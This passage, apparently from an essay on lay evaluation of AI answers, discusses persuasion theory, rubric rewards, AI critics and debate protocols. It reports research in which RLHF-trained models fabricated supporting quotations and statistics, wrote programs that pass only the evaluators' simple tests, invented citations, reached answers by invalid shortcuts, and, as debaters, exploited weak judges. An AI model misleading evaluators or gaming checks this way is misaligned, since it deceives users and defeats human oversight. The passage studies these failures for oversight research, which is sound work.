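Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is the best choice among simple pay schemes of this kind when the unmeasured task is essential, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They suggest this is why home remodeling contracts rarely reward timely completion. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

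When the worker keeps doing some of both tasks, a bonus can make sense. If the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, their result reduces to

best bonus = V − k × U

V is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, U is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and k is the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one. Suppose V is $6 and U is $10. If k is 0.5, the best bonus is $1. If k is 0.7, it is −$1, so the employer should discourage the measured task even though it is useful. If work on one task makes the other easier and k is −0.2, the best bonus is $8.

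In AI training, k is how much reasoning a model loses when training improves its facts. The comparison is loose because a model has no working hours to divide. A model that knows more facts may also reason better, so k could be negative. The Qwen3 model that Luo and colleagues trained to make better-supported claims also did better on GPQA, which fits a negative k. RLHF's usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model works like a smaller bonus, because it limits how much a model can change to gain approval.

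### Persuading a listener who can check one thing

Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) studies a listener who can verify only part of what a speaker claims. For example, a job applicant describes his performance in two previous jobs, and the employer has time to interview only one former boss. The applicant wants the job whether or not he deserves it.

Suppose a job applicant's performance in each of two past jobs is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and he deserves the new job if the two numbers add up to at least 1. An employer who always asks about the first job, and hires him if that number is at least 1/2, makes a mistake 1/4 of the time. Letting him choose which boss to call, and hiring him if that number is at least 2/3, reduces mistakes to 1/6, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. This rule still hires an applicant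 with 0.9 and 0.05, who doesn't deserve the job, and rejects one with 0.6 and 0.6, who does.

Letting the applicant choose helps because the employer can check either job, but a lay evaluator can check only an answer's facts, not its reasoning. Every speaker will claim that the reasoning is sound, so the claim gives the evaluator no information, and the rate of mistakes returns to 1/4.

Expert answers often need both correct facts and sound reasoning, so strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in the other. An evaluator who checks only facts, and accepts every answer that is good in both respects, will also accept every answer with good facts and bad reasoning. An evaluator who could check either part, and chose one at random for each answer, would catch about half of those answers. Developers could get a similar effect by having specialists review the reasoning in a random half of the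 answers that lay raters see.

*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who addresses many people, each of whom decides whether to verify the message. As verification becomes easier, the sender's best message becomes less informative, because extreme beliefs prompt people to check. The model assumes a speaker who plans what to say, but a language model can end up giving similar answers without planning to, because training reinforces whatever wins approval.

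### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

The best-known experiment on this argument, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers more convincing. It used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between the correct answer to a question and a tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem, an average of 34 tests.

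The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they observed that evaluators wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

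The team hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with Python experience to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. The readers could consult the passage, and the students could run the programs on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Each comparison covered 250 questions.

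| | Questions, judgments of similar arguments | Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' errors, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approvals, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose after training while correctness barely changed. The false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points for questions with the first reward model and by 18.3 points for programming. It counts only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on questions, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

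Wen and colleagues found that the model invented evidence when answering questions both before and after training, but its inventions were more convincing after training. Asked about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with a long quotation full of statistics, which the researchers identified as fabricated. The evaluator agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model also picked out real passages that seemed to support wrong answers, stopped contradicting itself, and made faulty causal claims that were harder to spot.

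On programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3%, but evaluators often rejected it after a single test. The trained model also used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely more on testing, and it made fewer of the obvious mistakes they looked for first.

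As a control, the team trained models on true correctness instead of approval. Correctness then increased, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the effect, rather than something else about the training.

The two tasks support different versions of the argument. The programming evaluators ran checks, and the model got better at passing checks of that kind, as the argument predicts. The readers could have searched the passage for the fabricated quotations, but they had only three minutes, which was short for a text of that length. So the reading result is better evidence that approval rewards detail that looks checkable than that it rewards accurate detail. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task, asked only whether outputs were correct, and didn't compare more and less capable evaluators.

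### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the question-answering result. They examined the original code while trying to build on it and found that the reward models were given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can reward an argument for sounding right but can't check its accuracy.

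The model in training rarely saw enough of the passage either, because the code cut it to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer had enough information to determine the answer. In their rerun, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training on Chatbot Arena votes with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which could take in whole passages, and showed the passages to the reward model too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they again cut the passages short for Llama 3.1 and hid them from the reward model, accuracy hardly rose above chance. But it didn't fall as the reward increased, unlike in their rerun of the original setup.

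According to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the original team replied that they limited the information on purpose, since real evaluators can't check long texts either. That is a reasonable defense of the reward model, which resembles a lay evaluator who can't judge the substance, but a poor reason to cut the passage for the model being trained. A model that can't find the right answer can gain approval only by becoming more persuasive, whereas today's chatbots often can find it.

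The reanalysis by Chandna and colleagues covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so it is unknown how convincing people would find the 28% of answers that were still wrong after the fixes. They didn't retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They consider the general risk plausible, especially for future models, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

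### Later evidence on training and approval

Other experiments have found more misleading answers after training on approval or persuasion. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On political questions, vague wording increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims increased by 4.2% and paltering (misleading people with true statements) by 4.1%. Paltering is the clearest example of an error that looking up the facts can't catch, but its increase was small.

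In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers trained two small Qwen3 models with a more extreme reward, based only on how far the models shifted a receiver's belief. Against a stubborn receiver, the larger model's average shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. The number of claims it fabricated more than doubled. The reward did not penalize false claims, so these results show what happens when evaluators check nothing.

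Evidence from released models is less direct. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked open models 900 questions about case law, science and medicine before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models, and this wasn't just because their answers were longer. A simple preference model that scored only surface features, such as the number of citations, and never checked whether the sources existed, scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time.

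These results fit the idea that rewarding models for looking well sourced leads them to invent sources. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting the data, that fabrication would rise most where the incentive was strongest, and it didn't. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, even when told to cite sources they had no information about. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, or scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to track, is "possibly, but not proven" the cause. Proving it would require changing the reward during training.

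The experiments provide strong evidence that training on approval raises approval. There is much weaker evidence that, in a realistic setup where the model has the information it needs and specialists provide some of the ratings, approval rises without better reasoning.

### Automatic checks and expert rubrics

Automatic checks avoid lay judgment, but most of them verify only the final answer, not the steps that led to it. Naboulsi summarizes a 2026 preprint by Ren and colleagues on models that reach correct answers through invalid shortcuts, such as trying options until one fits. The share of such solutions rose from 2.2% on easy questions to 37.4% on the hardest. Ren and colleagues present these figures as lower bounds because their detector missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed. The figures don't show that training on final answers caused the shortcuts. But rewarding correct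 final answers would reinforce shortcuts as much as valid solutions, which is the same problem as with lay approval.

Rubric rewards try to make the reasoning itself checkable. An expert writes a list of criteria for a question and gives each a number of points. A language model then marks which criteria an answer meets, and the total becomes the reward. For the 72-year-old smoker with sudden pain in his side, a physician might write:

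- tells him to get emergency care now: +10
- mentions that a leaking aorta can cause this pain: +8
- describes the usual course of a kidney stone: +2
- advises him to wait at home: −10

The answer with nine correct facts about kidney stones and the advice to wait would score −8. An answer with the advice to go to hospital but no mention of the aorta would score at least 10, even with a mistake about how often stones return. The grader doesn't need to know why the aorta matters, because the physician has already decided it does. Similarly, in MedThink-Bench, a weak model came close to experts' scores once it had the physicians' list of steps.

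Rubrics also take expert time to write. For its HealthBench test in 2025, OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for 5,000 health conversations, and training a model can require many more questions than testing one. In "Rubrics as Rewards" (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, had a language model write the rubrics from reference answers instead. They used these rubrics to train a small model on medical and scientific questions, and it did better on HealthBench than one trained on a judge's single overall score. Because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, the result shows that the model learned to meet such criteria better, including ones written by physicians. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles considerations that no rubric lists.

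A model could also learn to satisfy a criterion without learning the judgment behind it. If mentioning the aorta earns points often enough, the model may mention it to a 22-year-old whose scan has already shown a kidney stone. A physician writing the rubric could subtract points for needless alarm in that case, but only if they anticipated it.

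## Indirect ways to judge reasoning one cannot follow

A physician's rubric covers only the questions the physician foresaw. Someone with a new question and no expert to consult can still look for signs that an answer's reasoning is sound, without following the reasoning itself. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that can help a novice choose between two experts who disagree:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
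- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who certify experts, including degrees and licenses
- signs of interests or bias
- the experts' track records

He was writing in 2001 about human experts, and most of this evidence is weaker when the expert is a chatbot.

### Five kinds of evidence applied to a chatbot

A novice who can't assess an argument can still watch how experts respond to each other. Goldman thought that if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, the novice could reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. He also gave a little weight to quick, smooth replies, but warned that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses sound smooth too. Chatbots answer almost everything quickly and smoothly, and they rarely leave a point unanswered, so neither sign helps much in telling their good reasoning from bad.

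Agreement between sources is weak evidence when they aren't independent, and chatbots often aren't. Suppose one chatbot's answer leaves a user 80% confident in a claim. A second chatbot, trained on much of the same text, accepts 90% of the true claims that the first accepted but also 70% of the false ones. By Goldman's formula, its agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, which raises the user's confidence to 84%. Goldman thought a second expert who knows the first one's view can still add evidence by considering objections that the first overlooked, so a user may learn more by asking a second chatbot for objections than by asking whether it agrees.

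Degrees and licenses show that established experts were satisfied with someone's knowledge and methods. The nearest equivalent for a model is its score on a professional exam or a benchmark. But a medical license is evidence of a doctor's judgment partly because doctors also spend years treating patients under supervision, and a model can pass the licensing exam without that experience.

An expert witness who regularly works for the defense has a financial reason to keep testifying strongly for it. Training a chatbot on users' approval can also push its answers toward what the person asking would like to hear. A tenant with a legal question can test for this by asking it again while posing as the landlord. If the legal conclusion changes, at least one of the answers is probably wrong. If it stays the same, both could still be wrong, because a model can have a bias that doesn't depend on who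 is asking.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. If a user looks up 50 of a chatbot's answers and finds them all correct, a common rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/50, or 6%. This holds only for questions like those 50, and the questions a lay user can check are mostly ones that a lookup settles. The record may be weak evidence about the inference steps, since a model can reach correct answers through faulty proofs, as o3 often did on competition problems.

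Using this evidence well also takes some expertise. A novice may not know which license is relevant, which of a model's benchmarks resemble the question, or whether two experts learned from the same source. The evidence can improve a novice's guess, but the novice still has to trust someone.

### Asking for an explanation

Non-experts can instead ask the chatbot for its reasons and judge those. In 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers decide whether factual claims were true, some with a search engine and some with explanations from a language model. Those who read explanations worked faster than those who searched and were about as accurate. But they tended to follow the explanations even when the explanations were wrong.

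Si and colleagues then had the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This reduced the overreliance, but people did not do significantly better with the two-sided explanations than with search results. Adding explanations to search results did not help them do better either. Current models give wrong explanations less often than the older ones in the study, but a reader who generally follows explanations will follow the wrong ones too.

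*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with a stronger model. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a single adviser and argued for one of the statements. Participants were right 51.3% of the time before the conversation and 48.8% afterwards. The adviser defended the false statement as often as the true one, so equally persuasive advice on both sides would leave accuracy near 50%. A real chatbot gives correct advice more than half the time, but the result suggests that participants couldn't tell from the conversation whether the advice was correct.

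### Critics that look for errors

A critic, a model that looks for mistakes in an answer, can help a lay evaluator more than an explanation can if it names a mistake the evaluator can confirm. As Recchia and colleagues report, William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people who saw AI-written critiques of summaries identified about 50% more flaws than they did unassisted. However, most readers can judge a summary once they know where to look.

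Recchia and colleagues built FindTheFlaws to test critics on specialized subjects. It contains long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and the invented language Lojban. Most of the flawed solutions come with an expert's note on the error. Eight models judged whether each solution was correct and named any error they found. A Claude model decided whether the named error matched the one the expert noted.

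The table shows the best model's results. The columns on spotting flaws use F1, which here combines the share of approved solutions that were correct with the share of correct solutions that the model approved. The columns on naming errors give the share of flawed solutions for which the model named the error the expert had identified.

| Subject | Spotting flaws: best model | Spotting flaws: baseline | Naming the error: best model | Naming the error: baseline | Who set the baseline |
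|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80.4% | 34.4% | One clinician |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 81.9% | 84.6% | Three clinicians, by majority |
| US law, by sentence | 0.90 | 0.91 | 81.9% | 58.7% | Human experts |
| GPQA science questions | 0.80 | – | 69.1% | 78.5% | OpenAI's o3, given the correct solution |
| Problems that apply theorems | 0.87 | – | 87.4% | 90.5% | OpenAI's o3, given the correct solution |
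| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 76.8% | 59.6% | Human experts |
| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | – | – | 40.1% | 26.4% | Human experts |

Some of the scores for spotting flaws are less impressive than they look. Half of the GPQA solutions were flawed, so a critic that approved everything would score 0.67, compared with 0.80 for the best model. On the medical set, the clinician scored 0.55, close to the 0.44 that a critic would score by approving everything. Recchia and colleagues used several clinicians to establish the correct labels and note that a baseline from several clinicians might have been stronger.

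Recognizing that a solution is flawed and identifying the error are separate abilities. GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct GPQA solutions from flawed ones, but it was worse at identifying the error. A critic like that can lead an evaluator to reject a bad answer for a false reason.

The last row of the table is the closest to the problem of correct answers with faulty reasoning. These arguments correctly judged whether a program worked but misidentified what was wrong with it. The best model identified the error in 40% of them, and human experts in 26%. Recchia and colleagues say the experts agreed so little on this set that some items may be ambiguous. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do much better.

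A critic also raises false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are flawed, and a critic names the real error in 14 of them, misidentifies the error in 4, and reports an error in 8 of the 80 sound answers. Then only 14 of its 26 complaints are right. A lay evaluator can settle only the complaints that point to something checkable, as is also the case when an assistant checks a derivation.

### Two debaters and a lay judge

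In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate an answer in front of a human judge. Each debater tries to expose mistakes in the other's argument until the dispute comes down to something the judge can decide. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example with a large change to a program:

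1. The second debater claims that one function returns a wrong value.
2. The first debater traces the function's steps to defend it.
3. The second debater disputes one step, which relies on a library.
4. The first debater cites the library's documentation.
5. The second debater replies that the program runs on a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to check which version is installed, instead of working through a complicated program. The judge also learned from the debate that the answer depends on the version, which they wouldn't have thought to ask about.

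Carro and colleagues tested debate with the same kind of statements they used for the single adviser. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, but the final figure is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, for which the margin of error is about 10 points either way. When the researchers instead asked about a related statement after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the difference could easily be chance.

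Many of these statements could also be checked against the historical record, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that debate corrects factual mistakes than that it helps people judge a step in an argument.

Debate was less reliable when AI models acted as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges didn't help significantly, whereas weighted voting among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. This fits Goldman's point about agreement, since people probably make more varied mistakes than a few models do.

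Earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review also had mixed results. Debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see. Without such a text, judges haven't consistently done better with debate than when answering alone. A 2026 study found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Another study found that training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

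### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in the other side's argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported a problem from debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often support a wrong answer with a long argument whose steps each looked likely to be true. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false and that some step must be wrong, but could not tell which one. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

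Computers can quickly show that a certain 617-digit number is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose a debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none between X and its square root. At least one of these two claims is false. If an opponent could always tell which, they could factor the number by repeating the question with new values of X.

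The honest debater can only reply that one of the steps must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes this as the main way debate could fail to reach the result that a complete examination of the argument would.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules of debate to deal with flaws that neither debater can find. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice must then pick an estimate and claim that it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find the flaw, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing from hiding an error that even she can't locate.

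Alice can also lose with a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities of its parts would overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs toward rejecting sound arguments rather than accepting unsound ones. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because it defined stability under such changes with the wrong type of probability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors. Readers could have looked up every reference in the earlier version without noticing the error.

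Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen then developed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob either disputes a subclaim or shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob will catch an error about a quarter of the time if he checks one of the 66 at random, and 96% of the time if he checks ten.

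If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify, a single wrongly counted paper could overturn her claim. Checking ten of the 50 at random would catch it only 20% of the time. Under the new rules, Bob can win by pointing out that one error could overturn her claim.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number ρ (rho), which is 4 when two thirds of a large set of papers support the claim. Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ. If the debate goes through d levels of subclaims, his chance of reaching a false one at the end is at least

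1 / ρ^d

With 99 subclaims at each of three levels, there are 970,299 final questions. With ρ = 4, Bob has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing the error in one debate, so about 190 debates, each ending in one question for the judge, give him a 95% chance of exposing it. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if questions are its only source of information about human judgment.

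That limit affects much expert reasoning. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, one false step overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 100 and checking one step at random finds the flaw one time in 100. Similarly, the deadline for an appeal can depend on a single fact about the opponent. Debate still works in such cases if Bob knows where the flaw is, but the new protocols offer little help when he doesn't.

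Their proofs also assume that a person can easily verify the rule that connects the subclaims to the claim. In the example, the rule is that a claim is true if most of the papers on it are correct and support it. This is a warrant in Toulmin's sense. A lay judge may be able to confirm what each paper reports without knowing whether counting papers is a good way to settle the question. Mbeki went wrong at a similar step in his reading of the AZT studies.

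### Dividing the work between lay evaluators and experts

Another approach is to have lay evaluators confirm citations, quotations, figures and dates, and then have experts judge whether the conclusion follows. The experts receive the source and the relevant passage with the answer, so they don't have to spend time finding them.

Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate how long it takes to check legal answers. At the midpoints of their estimates, a lay evaluator takes 15 minutes per answer, which costs $6 at $24 an hour. A lawyer takes 30 minutes, which costs $60 at $120 an hour, or 45 minutes and $90 if the lawyer also checks the facts. A developer with 1,000 answers to evaluate and $12,000 to spend could therefore have lay evaluators check all of them, but could have lawyers check at most 200.

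Suppose also that 100 of the answers contain a false fact, another 200 contain a faulty inference, and each checker finds 80% of the errors they look for. The hourly rates and error rates are invented.

| Plan | Answers that lay evaluators check | Answers that lawyers review | False facts found | Faulty inferences found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers check everything | 0 | 133 | 11 | 21 |
| Divided work | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 17 |
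| Lawyers check only inferences | 0 | 200 | 0 | 32 |

Dividing the work between lay evaluators and lawyers finds about three times as many bad answers as having lawyers check everything. But it finds fewer faulty inferences than either of the other plans, because half of the money goes to lay evaluators. A lay evaluator finds one false fact for every $75, and a lawyer finds one faulty inference for every $375. If a faulty inference does more than five times as much harm as a false fact, the developer should spend the money on lawyers. A difference that large seems plausible when the faulty inference leads someone to miss an appeal deadline or overlook a leaking aorta.

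Some of a lawyer's work can be reused for many answers. Suppose a lawyer spends an hour, costing $120, listing the facts that change an appeal deadline, and a lay evaluator needs five more minutes, costing $2, to apply the list to an answer. By the third answer, this costs less in total than having a lawyer review each one. Such a list works for questions that come up repeatedly and have conditions a layperson can recognize. It wouldn't work for deciding whether a shop took reasonable care, because that depends on how the details compare with other cases.

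An AI critic could also help choose which answers the lawyers see. With the rates in the earlier example, 18 of every 26 answers that the critic flags are flawed, so lawyers who review 100 flagged answers would find about 55 faulty inferences instead of 17. But the critic may miss the same kind of flaw every time, and then no lawyer would see it. To look for such flaws, developers could choose some of the 100 answers, perhaps 20, at random, though this would lower the number of flaws found to about 48.
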